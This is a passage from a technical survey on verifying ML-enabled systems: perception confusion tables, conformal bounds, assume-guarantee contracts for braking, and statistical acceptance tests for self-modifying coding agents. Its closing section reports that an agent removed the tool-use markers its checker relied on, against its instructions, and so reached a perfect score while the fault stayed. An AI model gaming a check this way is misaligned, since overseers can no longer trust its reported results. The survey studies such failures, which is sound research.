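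*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML Enabled Systems* introduced perception contracts in 2023 and used algorithms to learn them from a finite set of images, again for lane keeping and crop rows. In *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues apply them to an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through gates. Their method narrows down the conditions in which a contract guarantees safety and can identify dangerous conditions, such as a low sun. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a contract in reverse at run time to work out which true states could have produced a given report.

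A contract gives an exact guarantee only while the network satisfies it. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that an engineer cannot use the contract to work out how likely an accident is when the network violates it. An engineer can calculate the probability of an accident from a confusion table, provided the table's rates are right.

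### Error bounds from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a set of measured errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose an engineer has 999 images with known positions, sorts the network's errors on them from smallest to largest, and takes the 950th as the bound. If the next image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th among all the errors, so it has at least a 95% chance of falling within the bound.

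The method works for any network and any distribution of errors. Its main condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the images, with the new image included, is equally likely. The 95% is an average over all the states in the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error exceeds the bound 1% of the time near the centre line and 20% of the time near the edge. If a fifth of the images come from near the edge, the overall rate is 4.8%. A new controller that kept the aircraft near the edge half the time would raise the rate to 10.5%, although the network has not changed.

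An engineer can reduce this problem with state-dependent bounds, dividing the states into regions and calculating a separate bound for each. The bound for the centre can be much tighter because the large errors near the edge no longer determine it. The engineer can then calculate every position the aircraft might reach if each report is wrong by no more than the bound for its region.

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) tests this on mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must build momentum to climb a hill. The sets of reachable positions were significantly smaller than with bounds that depend on time. A later version, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), chooses the regions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly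 varies candidate divisions and selects among them. It gave less pessimistic results than earlier methods in two case studies.

The chances of an excessive error add up over a run, so long runs need stricter bounds and more data. With 99.9% bounds, the chances add up to 4% over 40 images, but each region needs at least 999 images of its own.

Scarbro and Mangal compared conformal prediction with their own intervals on a model of TaxiNet. They used each method to build a shield, software that blocks steering commands whose estimated risk is too high. A run of 20 steps could end safely, fail, or get stuck because the shield blocked every command. The results below are for the settings with the fewest failures.

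| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Intervals on the confusion table | 32% | 46% | 22% |

The conformal shield prevented failures mainly by stopping the aircraft. With settings chosen to maximize safe runs, 25% of its runs were safe, compared with 38% for a simpler shield that treats the table's rates as exact. None of these results would be acceptable on an airfield. The interval shield's formal guarantee is also weak over 20 steps. Even the strictest setting tested, which requires each command to be safe with a probability of at least 95%, guarantees only a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, probability that the whole run is safe.

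### When the light changes

Watson and colleagues divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and made a confusion table for each. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far within 40 steps.

| Light in steps 1–20 | Light in steps 21–40 | Probability of failure |
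|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Random at every step | Random at every step | 30.7% |

These calculations assume that the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting near the centre line and heading straight, and that it otherwise starts in the worst possible state. If it is certain to start well, the risk in bright light falls from 3.0% to about 0.9%.

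The last row is for a single table covering all the images. Its risk of 30.7% is about ten times the risk in bright light and little more than half the risk in the dark. A confidence interval would not reveal the problem. TaxiNet's accuracy for heading over all 11,108 images is 70%, with a 95% interval of less than one percentage point either way. This interval is correct for the mixture of images in the data, but it includes neither 91% nor 54%.

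Watson and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any order of bright and dark periods, so engineers can use it when they cannot predict the light. From suitable starting conditions, the risk over k periods of 20 steps is at most 1 − (1 − 0.306)ᵏ, which is 84% after five periods. They advise taking the absolute figures "with a grain of salt" because the model of the aircraft is simple, but the difference between bright and dark is too large to ignore.

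Separate tables help only with conditions that someone has thought of and photographed. A table made in dry weather contains no information about snow. Păsăreanu replies that a system should at least be safe in the average case. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) goes further by adapting the guarantee to new conditions, but this requires data from those conditions.

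### When errors repeat

The Markov chain draws a new report from the table at every step, so it treats errors on successive images as independent, but camera errors often aren't. For the invented table with three positions, suppose that glare makes the network report "right" on every image in 5% of runs, and that it reports "left" on every image in another 5%. A large collection of images from different runs could produce the same table as before, but the aircraft would leave the taxiway within two steps in 10% of runs instead of 0.5%.

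Neither Păsăreanu and colleagues nor Watson and colleagues measure how strongly errors on successive images are correlated, but the lighting results offer indirect evidence. The accuracy figures imply that about 43% of the images were bright. If 43% of runs were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout, the average risk would be about 33%, close to the 31% for light that changes randomly at every step. In this case, lasting darkness hardly changes the average, but it concentrates the risk in the dark runs. Glare or a dirty lens could have a larger effect.

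The run-time check depends on the same assumption. Three images in a row would fail the check only 0.6% of the time if failures were independent, but if the failures share a cause, the figure could be much closer to the 18% rate for a single image.

Perception contracts are less vulnerable to correlated errors because their proof covers every sequence of reports within the permitted sets, including one where all the errors point the same way. Summing the failure probabilities of conformal bounds is also valid for correlated errors, as long as each bound holds for the images the aircraft encounters, which is not guaranteed in a closed loop.

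### What a coarse grid hides

Watson and colleagues treat all distances from 1.6 to 4.8 metres on one side of the line as one state. An aircraft 1.7 metres from the line is more than 6 metres from the limit, while one at 4.7 metres is only 3.3 metres from it. The model gives both aircraft the same error rates and the same predicted future. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that this can introduce inaccuracies, and Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee does not cover the error from the grid.

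Suppose the network is right only 40% of the time in the outermost tenth of a cell and 95% of the time in the rest. The table would show an accuracy of 89.5%. An aircraft drifting outwards has to pass through that outer tenth, where it most needs a correction and the network is least reliable. Hsieh and colleagues saw an improvement with smaller cells, which confirms that cell size matters.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also simplified their model by treating errors in position and heading as independent. Watson and colleagues' table for dark images contradicts this assumption. When the aircraft was left of the line and heading straight, TaxiNet reported "on the line, heading left", which is wrong on both counts, 765 times and the correct state only 125 times. The controller in Păsăreanu and colleagues' coarser model happens to turn right after either report, so this common double error does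 no harm. Simplifying the table can therefore either overstate or hide a risk.

A finer grid would reduce these problems but would need far more data. With 128 × 128 cells, the 11,108 TaxiNet images would average less than one per cell.

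## Emergency braking: exact contracts supported by statistical evidence

Watson and colleagues objected that perception contracts give no measure of the risk once the network violates them. ScenicProver, a verification tool built by Vin and colleagues, partly addresses this objection. It keeps every contract exact and attaches a lower bound on the probability that the component meets it. It then uses these bounds to calculate one for the whole system. The main case study is a car that must brake before it gets too close to the car in front.

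### Contracts for a braking car

A contract (A, G) pairs an assumption A about a component's surroundings with the component's guarantee G. A run satisfies the contract if A ⇒ G is true of it, so any run in which A is false satisfies the contract.

Suppose a distance sensor has the contract "if the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, the reading is within 0.2 metres of the true distance". A better sensor has the contract "the reading is always within 0.1 metres". Every run that satisfies the second contract also satisfies the first, so the second refines the first. In general, a contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

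(A₁, G₁) refines (A₂, G₂) if A₂ ⇒ A₁ and (A₁ ⇒ G₁) ⇒ (A₂ ⇒ G₂), for every possible run.

Composition gives the contract for two components that work together. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, first rewrite each guarantee as "G, or A is false". With guarantees in this form, the combined contract is

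- assumption: (A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬(G₁ ∧ G₂)
- guarantee: G₁ ∧ G₂.

The second half of the assumption removes any condition that one component supplies to the other. Let P mean "the reading is accurate" and B mean "the car brakes in time". The perception system guarantees P and assumes nothing. The controller guarantees B assuming P, so its guarantee becomes "B, or P is false". Together they guarantee P ∧ B. The combined assumption is P ∨ ¬(P ∧ B), which is always true, so the pair assumes nothing about its surroundings.

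Composing contracts can also reveal a condition that nobody wrote down. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) combines a supervisor that sets a car's speed with a vehicle that carries out the command. On a clear road with an obstacle d metres away, the supervisor may command any speed from d/10 to d/5. The vehicle's contract assumes a command of at least 2 whenever the car is supposed to move. At 16 metres the supervisor may command 1.6, which the vehicle's contract does not cover. The composed contract therefore also assumes that the obstacle is at least 20 metres away whenever the road counts as clear.

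Contracts that depend on each other need more care. If the perception system assumed smooth driving and the controller assumed accurate readings, a run with jerky driving and wrong readings would satisfy both contracts, because both assumptions would be false. Kanno and colleagues prove that, in their setting, local contracts guarantee the overall specification exactly when each component's specified behaviour satisfies its neighbours' assumptions and those assumptions are not circular. In the braking study, the perception contract assumes nothing about the controller, so the assumptions are not circular.

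### Three kinds of evidence

Engineers describe random driving situations for ScenicProver in a programming language called Scenic. They can then support each contract in one of three ways:

- Testing: the tool simulates runs and calculates a lower bound on the probability of success.
- Proof: an engineer proves the contract in the proof assistant Lean, which gives a probability of 1.
- Assumption: an engineer enters a probability and a confidence from elsewhere, such as a manufacturer's specification.

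Under the refinement rule, evidence for one contract also supports any contract it refines. If the evidence shows, at confidence c, that a run satisfies C₁ with probability at least p, and C₁ refines C₂, then the same bound holds for C₂ at the same confidence, because every run that satisfies C₁ also satisfies C₂.

For example, if tests show that the better sensor meets its 0.1-metre contract in at least 97% of runs, at 99% confidence, both figures also apply to the weaker contract. The true success rate for the weaker contract may be higher, but finding that out would take more tests.

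Here the rule applies only if refinement between contracts holds for every possible run, with no tolerance. All the uncertainty is in the evidence, and chaining many refinements does not add to it.

### The braking study

The car must always stay more than 5 metres from the car in front. The contract limits the speed and acceleration of both cars and assumes that the following car starts from rest beyond a certain buffer distance. Three simulated sensors measure the distance.

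| Sensor | Simulated error | Manufacturer's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | sometimes too high, especially for narrow vehicles | within 0.1 m if the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 m wide |
| Laser | sometimes too low in rain or snow | within 0.1 m in clear weather |
| Camera | a small random error | none |

The camera stands for a learned component, but the simulation contains no neural network, only random noise added to the true distance.

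The perception system outputs the median of the three readings. If the radar and laser are both within 0.1 metres of the truth, so is the median, however wrong the camera is. This is because the median is either one of those two readings or a camera reading that lies between them. Vin and colleagues used this argument to prove the perception contract for wide vehicles in clear weather, which made up about 35% of the situations, and tested the other 65%.

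The whole argument uses four contracts.

| Component | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | the distance is within 0.1 m of the truth at every step | proof for 35% of situations, tests for the rest |
| Controller | full braking if the measured distance is at most the safety threshold plus 0.1 m | proof |
| Brakes | full braking reduces the speed by a fixed amount per step, or to zero | assumed for 99% of runs, at 99.9% confidence |
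| Speedometer | the speed is exact | assumed |

The controller's extra 0.1 metres allows for the perception error. When the true distance reaches the threshold, the measured distance is at most 0.1 metres higher, so the car still brakes. Vin and colleagues proved in Lean that the four contracts together imply that the car stays more than 5 metres away.

They compared this approach with testing the perception system in all situations, allowing eight hours for each.

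| | Tested everywhere | Tested where the proof does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs that counted | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Situations covered by the proof | 0 | 1,876 |
| Failures | 220 | 197 |
| Measured success rate | 93.88% | 96.43% |
| Lower bound for perception, at 99.9% confidence | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for the whole car, at 99.8% confidence | 91.55% | 94.59% |

In the second approach, the tool draws a random situation and first checks the weather and the width of the vehicle ahead to see whether the proof applies. If it does, the situation counts as a success and needs no simulation. After 15 minutes, this approach had given a bound of 93.27% for the whole car, better than the first approach achieved in eight hours.

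The final bound allows a failure probability of up to 5.41%. Of this, 3.57 percentage points are failures the tests found, 0.84 account for the limited number of tests, and 1 comes from the brakes. More testing could remove only the 0.84. One reading that is wrong by more than 0.1 metres counts as a failure even if the car stops safely, so not all of these failures are near-collisions.

For the same reason, the comparison does not show that contracts work better than testing the whole car. The first approach, which Vin and colleagues call monolithic, tests only the perception contract and uses the same evidence as the second for everything else. A test of the whole car would count a run as a failure only if the car came within 5 metres. With no failures in 3,594 runs, the bound would have been about 99.8%.

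The two sets of tests sample the same scenario, so their success rates should be similar, but 93.88% and 96.43% are too far apart for chance to explain. If the proof's assumptions held in the simulator, testing everywhere should have produced failures in about 3.6% of runs instead of 6.1%. Perhaps the simulated radar or laser sometimes fails to meet its manufacturer's guarantee, in which case part of the improvement would come from a false assumption.

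A second case study has a fairer baseline, which tests exactly the drone's requirement. An inspection drone must stay more than 1 metre from a wall and the floor while making progress towards them. In eight hours, the baseline ran 1,752 simulated flights without a failure, which gave a lower bound of 99.61% on the probability of meeting the requirement, at 99.9% confidence. With contracts, 1,738 simulated flights and 1,980 situations covered by a proof raised the bound to 99.81%. The proof assumes that the satellite and camera positioning are accurate to 0.3 metres in good conditions. If this assumption holds, the contracts halve the bound on the failure probability for the same effort.

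### Adding failure probabilities and confidences

Suppose tests show that each of two components violates its contract with probability at most 0.01, at 97.5% confidence. The components may fail together, separately or in any other pattern. In every case,

Pr[at least one fails] ≤ Pr[the first fails] + Pr[the second fails] ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

The same argument works for the confidence. Each test procedure gives a false bound with probability at most 0.025, so the chance that at least one of the two bounds is false is at most 0.05. The joint failure probability is therefore at most 0.02, at 95% confidence. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, proves that the failure probabilities and the shortfalls in confidence can each be summed in this way for any number of contracts.

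The rule does not require independence, but the result weakens quickly as the number of components grows. The table also gives the values for components that fail independently and have independent evidence.

| Components | Failure bound | Confidence | Failure bound if independent | Confidence if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 95% | 0.020 | 95.1% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 75% | 0.096 | 77.6% |
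| 40 | 0.40 | 0% | 0.331 | 36.3% |
| 50 | 0.50 | none | 0.395 | 28.2% |

With 50 components, the shortfalls in confidence add up to 125%, so the calculation supports no conclusion. Raising each component's confidence to 99.9% would restore 95% overall, but the failure bound would still be 0.5. Even assuming independence, which the product rule for unreliable hardware relied on, the bound would fall only to about 0.4.

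To bring the total down to 0.01 at 95% confidence, each of the 50 components would need a bound of 0.0002 at 99.9% confidence, which takes about 34,500 tests per component without a failure. Testing the assembled system directly would take 299. Splitting a system into contracts therefore saves effort only if engineers can prove most of them or reuse existing evidence. A proved contract adds nothing to either sum, so a system with 48 proved components and two tested ones has the same bound as a system with only the two tested components.

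ScenicProver adds failure probabilities but multiplies confidences, so two bounds that each have 99.9% confidence give a bound for the car with 99.8% confidence. Multiplying is valid if the pieces of evidence are independent, which Vin and colleagues state as an assumption. They also note that one simulated run can provide evidence for several contracts, which would make that evidence dependent. Adding the two shortfalls from 100% is valid even if the evidence is dependent, and it lowers the car's confidence only from 99.8001% to 99.8%.

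Engineers who combine contracts for two AI agents working in sequence often must also assume that, if the handoff between the agents is in order, the second agent's chance of keeping its contract does not depend on whether the first kept its own. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes this assumption and aims to certify such chains without it.

The individual bounds must also be correct before anyone adds them. Huang analyses 456 runs of a customer-service agent, four at each of 114 tasks. The agent never broke a rule against making more than one tool call per message. Applying the 3/n rule to all 456 runs would bound the violation rate at 0.66%, but attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes. Counting each task once raises the bound to 2.6%.

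### One compromise or many uncertain components

Boiten and Derrick also separated exact steps from inexact ones, but their method has only one inexact step, the compromise, where the engineer fixes the buffer size. The braking argument is inexact wherever a contract rests on tests or assumptions. ScenicProver prints the whole argument as a tree, with the number of tests or the word "Assumed" beside each such contract, so a reviewer can find the uncertain parts as easily as the marked compromise in Boiten and Derrick's method.

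The two methods give the engineer different information about a deviation. A buffer with 256 places has an exact specification that describes what happens to the next item. When the perception system violates its contract, the engineer knows only that some reading was wrong by more than 0.1 metres. But the contract comes with a bound on how often this happens, while the compromise has one only if the engineer chooses a metric based on use.

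An engineer could recover some of the missing information by adding a second, weaker contract for the same component. Readings might meet the original bound of 0.1 metres in 95% of runs and the weaker bound of 2 metres in 99.9%. The weaker contract would be a concession with a probability attached, and a more cautious controller could rely on it.

### When one component changes another's tests

These sums are valid only if every bound refers to the same distribution of runs. In ScenicProver, that distribution comes from simulating the complete car in traffic, so it depends on every component. A new controller can take the car into situations where nobody tested the perception system.

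A failure rate measured for the brakes can become wrong when another component changes. The brakes' contract requires a certain loss of speed whenever the car brakes fully, so a run without full braking satisfies it automatically. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car braked fully in 10% of the test runs and the brakes were too weak in a tenth of those. The contract failed in 1% of runs and held in 99%, the figure that Vin and colleagues assume. The manufacturer then installs a more cautious perception system that makes the car brake fully in every run. The same brakes now violate their contract in 10% of runs. The bound for the whole car should fall from 94.59% to 85.59%, but the calculation still gives 94.59% if the engineer keeps the old figure for the brakes.

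Vin and colleagues only partly address this problem. Their rules require the evidence to share one distribution, but they have no rule for transferring evidence to another. They argue that engineers who change one component need to re-test or verify only that component. This is true if the rest of the evidence consists of proofs, which cover every run, but test results for an unchanged component may no longer apply. The simulator's distribution may also differ from that of real roads, a problem Vin and colleagues leave to future work.

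Huang explicitly forbids such transfers. The customer-service agent restored phone lines with expired contracts in 30 of the 32 runs where the rule against this applied. A gate that blocks these restorations would enforce the rule exactly. But a blocked agent would then do something else, so the test results for the other rules would not carry over to the system with the gate.

Some researchers bound the effect of a change instead of repeating every test. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) considers a vehicle or robot whose neighbours react to its movements. It applies conformal prediction to the neighbours' behaviour under the current plan to calculate a safety distance. A new plan changes that behaviour, so the method adds a margin to the distance before the new plan is used. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*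 (2026) does the same for successive versions of a controller. Both methods need a limit on how strongly the change can affect the system's behaviour, and the guarantee for the new version is valid only if that limit is correct.

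## Self-modifying programs that accept changes on statistical tests

In the braking study, engineers chose when to replace a component and what to test again. Some AI agents repeatedly replace parts of their own code. Such an agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary code around the model that contains its instructions and tools. The agent writes a new version of the harness, and a fixed rule determines whether to keep it. Refinement cannot serve as that rule, because neither version fully meets the specification.

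Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes the strictest rule, under which a program rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected success. The program may also change its definition of success if it proves that the new definition is better by the standards of the old one.

Nobody knows how to prove that a change will improve a language-model agent, since even a useful-looking tool may confuse it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) test changes on benchmarks instead. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents and repeatedly picks one to edit its own code, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The underlying language models stay the same. After 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first. On Polyglot, a benchmark in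 several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

These gains are large, but the individual comparisons behind them were noisy. Most working agents attempted 60 SWE-bench tasks, and only the strongest attempted 200. If two equally good agents each solve 40% of such tasks and their results are independent, their scores on 60 tasks will differ by 9 points or more nearly a third of the time.

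### Better on average, or more correct

Ali Mili and his colleagues developed a stricter way to compare two faulty programs, called relative correctness. Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues (2018), in *Programming Without Refinement*, define it using a program's competence domain, the set of inputs on which it satisfies the specification. For programs without random or open choices, P′ is more correct than P if

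competence domain of P′ ⊇ competence domain of P.

The definition includes the case where the two sets are equal. The programs may also give different outputs for the same input, as long as both outputs are allowed.

In one example, a program receives a natural number s and must return a number from s² to s³. A program that returns s is right only for 0 and 1. Another, which returns 2s³ − 3s² + 2, is right only for 1 and 2. Neither is more correct than the other. A program that returns s² is right for every s, so it is more correct than both.

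Now suppose an agent's old version passes 90 of 100 test cases and its new version passes 95.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 87 | 3 |
| Old version fails | 8 | 2 |

The new version is better on average but not more correct, because it fails three cases that used to pass. If those three cases make up 20% of the inputs in use and the other 97 share the rest equally, the old version succeeds 92% of the time and the new one 78%.

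Benabdelali and colleagues note that a more correct program is at least as reliable as the original for every distribution of inputs. The converse is also true, since a program that fails on even one input that the original handled correctly is less reliable under a distribution that consists of that input alone. Relative correctness therefore avoids the dependence on the operating distribution that weakens most statistical evidence.

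Relative correctness is easier to achieve than refinement. Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues (2016), in *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhancements*, prove that P′ refines P exactly when P′ is more correct for every possible specification, so a developer with only one specification needs P′ to be more correct for that one alone. Their method starts with a program that always fails and enlarges its competence domain, the set of inputs on which it meets the specification, step by step. In Benabdelali and colleagues' example of a program that breaks text into lines, the success rate on random tests rose from 4% to 9%, 10%, 90% and then 100%. The developer can stop once the program is reliable enough. *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (2016) applies the idea to faulty programs that remain faulty after a repair.

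Benabdelali and colleagues remark that being less correct can be seen as an instance of retrenchment, with a suitable concession. They do not state the concession, but for programs that always return a result, "the less correct program's output violates the specification" would work. The more correct program is then the abstract model, and the obligation is that, for each input, either both outputs satisfy the specification or the concession holds. If the old version is the concrete model and the new one the abstract, this obligation fails on exactly the three lost cases.

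Tests can disprove relative correctness but cannot prove it. Even if the new version had passed all 90 cases that the old version passed, the 3/n rule would only show, at 95% confidence, that it fails on at most about 3.3% of the inputs the old version handles correctly.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test. Its Statistical Gödel Machine can check changes from any source. It runs the current and proposed versions under matching conditions, such as the same random seeds, records the difference in score for each pair of runs, and tests the average difference.

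One version of the test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value. If every difference lies between a and b, the lower bound on the true gain from n pairs is

average difference − (b − a) × √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

The system accepts a change only if the lower confidence bound on its gain, at level 1 − α, is above zero. The probability of accepting a change that brings no gain is therefore at most α.

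The default test works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. After each pair of runs, it multiplies the stake by 1 + λX, where X is the difference between the runs, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and λ is the fraction of the stake at risk. If the change brings no gain, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The system can therefore check the stake after every pair and stop as soon as it reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. The 2025 version of the method carried the stake over from one proposal to the next, so evidence for a good change could help a bad one get accepted. In a 2026 revision, the test for each proposal starts at 1.

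A 5% risk for each change would soon add up, so Wu and colleagues fix a budget δ for the whole series. With at most B proposals, proposal number t gets

α = δ / (t × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/B)).

For δ = 0.1 and B = 10, the first proposal is tested at level 0.034 and the tenth at 0.0034. The ten levels sum to 0.1, so the probability of ever accepting a change that brings no gain is at most 0.1. As with the contracts for the braking car, this bound holds even if the tests depend on each other.

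Another schedule first screens each proposal with a few short runs and spends part of the budget only on proposals that advance to a full test. In a trial where Wu and colleagues artificially added 4 percentage points to the proposals' accuracy in the full test, this schedule accepted a change at the first full test, while the ordinary one accepted none. According to the revision, the new schedule has no general advantage.

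### Which improvements did the tests certify?

The 2025 experiments covered image classifiers, game-playing programs and a search for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

| Experiment | Pairs of runs | Average change | Decision in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 25 to 30 | about +2.3 points | accepted |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 30 | +5.51 points | accepted, with nine other proposals rejected |
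| ImageNet-100 (images) | 12 | −4.03 points | rejected |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 19 | −45.7, on a scale up to 500 | all eight proposals rejected |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 19 | +513 | accepted |
| Rastrigin (lowest point) | 80 to 100 | 0.55 lower, from about 21.4 | accepted twice, rejected once |

The ImageNet-100 result shows why a second test matters. The proposed change seemed to improve accuracy by 2.9 points in the short screening runs, but it made the classifier 4 points worse in longer runs with more seeds.

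The 2026 revision no longer counts most of the acceptances (those for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and LunarLander) as certified. For the same 25 pairs on CIFAR-10, the lower bound fell from just above zero in the 2025 text to about −80 percentage points in the revision.

The reason is the range b − a, because one classifier's accuracy could be up to 100 points above or below the other's. With 30 pairs and α = 0.1, Hoeffding's bound then requires an average gain of about 39 points. The gain of 5.51 points on CIFAR-100 may well be real, but the bound cannot certify it with only 30 pairs. For LunarLander, Wu and colleagues scaled the differences by 600, although some were as large as 1,345. The Rastrigin acceptances used error levels of 30% to 35%.

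The revision adds a short ImageNet-100 run, limited in advance to two attempts, which accepted one change and rejected the other. It also adds simulations of 40 consecutive proposals, with 2,000 runs per setting. Each simulated test result is −1 or +1, and a false acceptance is an accepted change that brings no gain.

| Gain from the strong proposals | Error level | Runs with a false acceptance | Useful changes accepted per run |
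|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% for each test | 3.95% | 5.36 |
| 0.25 | 5% for the whole run | 0.15% | 5.03 |
| 0.10 | 5% for each test | 3.95% | 1.30 |
| 0.10 | 5% for the whole run | 0.15% | 0.32 |

When the gains are large, the shared budget prevents nearly all false acceptances and loses few useful changes, but it loses three quarters of the useful changes when the gains are small. Almost all the false acceptances were changes that made no difference.

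### The price of each further change

Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1 and the old version's average is known exactly. By Hoeffding's inequality, certifying an observed gain of 0.02 takes about

n = ln(1/α) / (2 × 0.02²)

tests. For α = 0.05 this is about 3,700, and if α has been halved twenty times it is about 21,000. Each halving adds about 870 tests.

The schedule of significance levels determines how fast the evidence needed to accept each new change grows. The levels in both columns below sum to at most 0.05, however many changes there are.

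| Change number k | Tests if α = 0.05/2ᵏ | Tests if α = 0.05/(k(k + 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| 10 | 12,400 | 9,600 |
| 20 | 21,100 | 11,300 |
| 1,000 | 870,000 | 21,000 |

These figures are optimistic. If the true gain is exactly 0.02, the observed gain will be below 0.02 about half the time. If the old version's average is also uncertain, the paired differences range from −1 to 1, and the test needs four times as many pairs.

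Pass/fail tasks allow a test that needs less data. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, count only the tasks on which the two versions disagree. If neither version is better, each is equally likely to win a disagreement. In the earlier example, the new version won eight disagreements and lost three. It would win at least eight of eleven by chance 11% of the time, so the test would not accept the change at the 5% level. Their formula for the smallest detectable gain implies that about 920 tasks, instead of 15,000 pairs, are enough to detect a gain of 0.02 when the two versions disagree on 5% of tasks.

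With 1,000 cases in the same proportions, the new version would succeed on 80 cases where the old one failed, and fail on 30 where the old one succeeded. The probability of such a result by chance is about one in a million, so the test would accept the change despite the 30 new failures. More data makes the estimate of average performance more precise, but it doesn't stop the test from accepting changes that break cases that already worked.

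A fixed limit on the tests for each change eventually stops progress. In Wu and colleagues' simulated setting, with a gain of 0.10 and at most 512 observations, their test accepts the change 24% of the time if it is the first to reach a full test, 4.6% if it is the tenth and 1% if it is the fortieth. No test could exceed 62%, 15% and 4%, respectively, at the same error levels. They prove that, under these conditions, the system will accept only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever and good proposals keep coming. With limited evidence, a real gain can raise the probability of acceptance above the error level only by a limited factor. The error levels have a finite sum, so the expected number of acceptances is also finite.

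### Reusing the same test set

The error levels are correct only if each proposal is independent of the data used to test it. An agent that sees its results on the same benchmark every time can adapt to that benchmark. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) warns that changes selected by measured performance can overfit in this way. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The first agent scored almost the same on both sets, so the gap is probably not just because the smaller set was easier.

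Wu and colleagues' revision restricts the claim to the average over a fixed pool of items. The guarantee holds if the system draws new random items from the pool for every test, even after the agent has learned a lot about the pool. It does not extend to examples outside the pool.

Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, keeps the guarantee for new examples by limiting what the agent learns from the test set. The agent can study separate development data, but the only test result it receives is which of its candidates, if any, was accepted. Its next candidates therefore depend on the test set only through the history of these decisions. Sun and colleagues count all possible histories in advance and divide the error budget among them.

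For example, suppose an agent proposes eight candidates per round and has had two accepted before round 10. The acceptances could have fallen in any of 36 pairs of rounds, with 64 combinations of candidates for each pair, which makes 2,304 possible histories. With a total budget of 0.05, each candidate in round 10 is tested at a level of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Because the number of tests depends on the logarithm of the level, this stricter level requires only about seven times as much data as a single test at 5%.

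One experiment compared acceptance rules on a program that predicts forest types from map data. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and every rule used the same 2,000 test examples throughout a run. A change counted as false if it brought no gain on 50,000 separate examples.

| Rule | Changes accepted per run | False changes in 30 runs | Final gain in accuracy (points) |
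|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the best-scoring candidate | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Selection as in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 6.4 | 34 | 3.89 |
| Budget split equally, an option in the Statistical Gödel Machine | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE made no false changes and gained almost as much accuracy as the rule that made 75. But the equal split also made no false changes, so the experiment does not show that adapting to the test set causes errors once the error budget accounts for repeated testing. REUSE probably gained more than the equal split because its schedule gives a first-round candidate a significance level 50 times as high. With 10,000 test examples the difference nearly disappears, with REUSE gaining 7.19 points and the equal split 6.90.

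Some agents also write their own tests. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, notes that the usual guarantees assume data and tests that do not depend on the agent. When this assumption fails, the guarantees no longer apply, though the conclusion may still be true. Sengupta's system extends the Statistical Gödel Machine's test to allow for changes in the agent's own inputs. On 52 SWE-bench problems, the system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. Sengupta left the extended test out of these runs because it took too long, so the results provide no evidence about it.

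### Properties outside the test

A budget limits only false claims about the score. Zhang and colleagues had their system try to reduce a fault where an agent writes that it has used a tool when it has not. Their checking program looked for markers that the agent's code inserted whenever it used a tool. After two changes, one version reached a perfect score by removing the markers, which its instructions forbade. The fault remained, but the checking program could no longer detect it, so more test cases would only have confirmed the perfect score.

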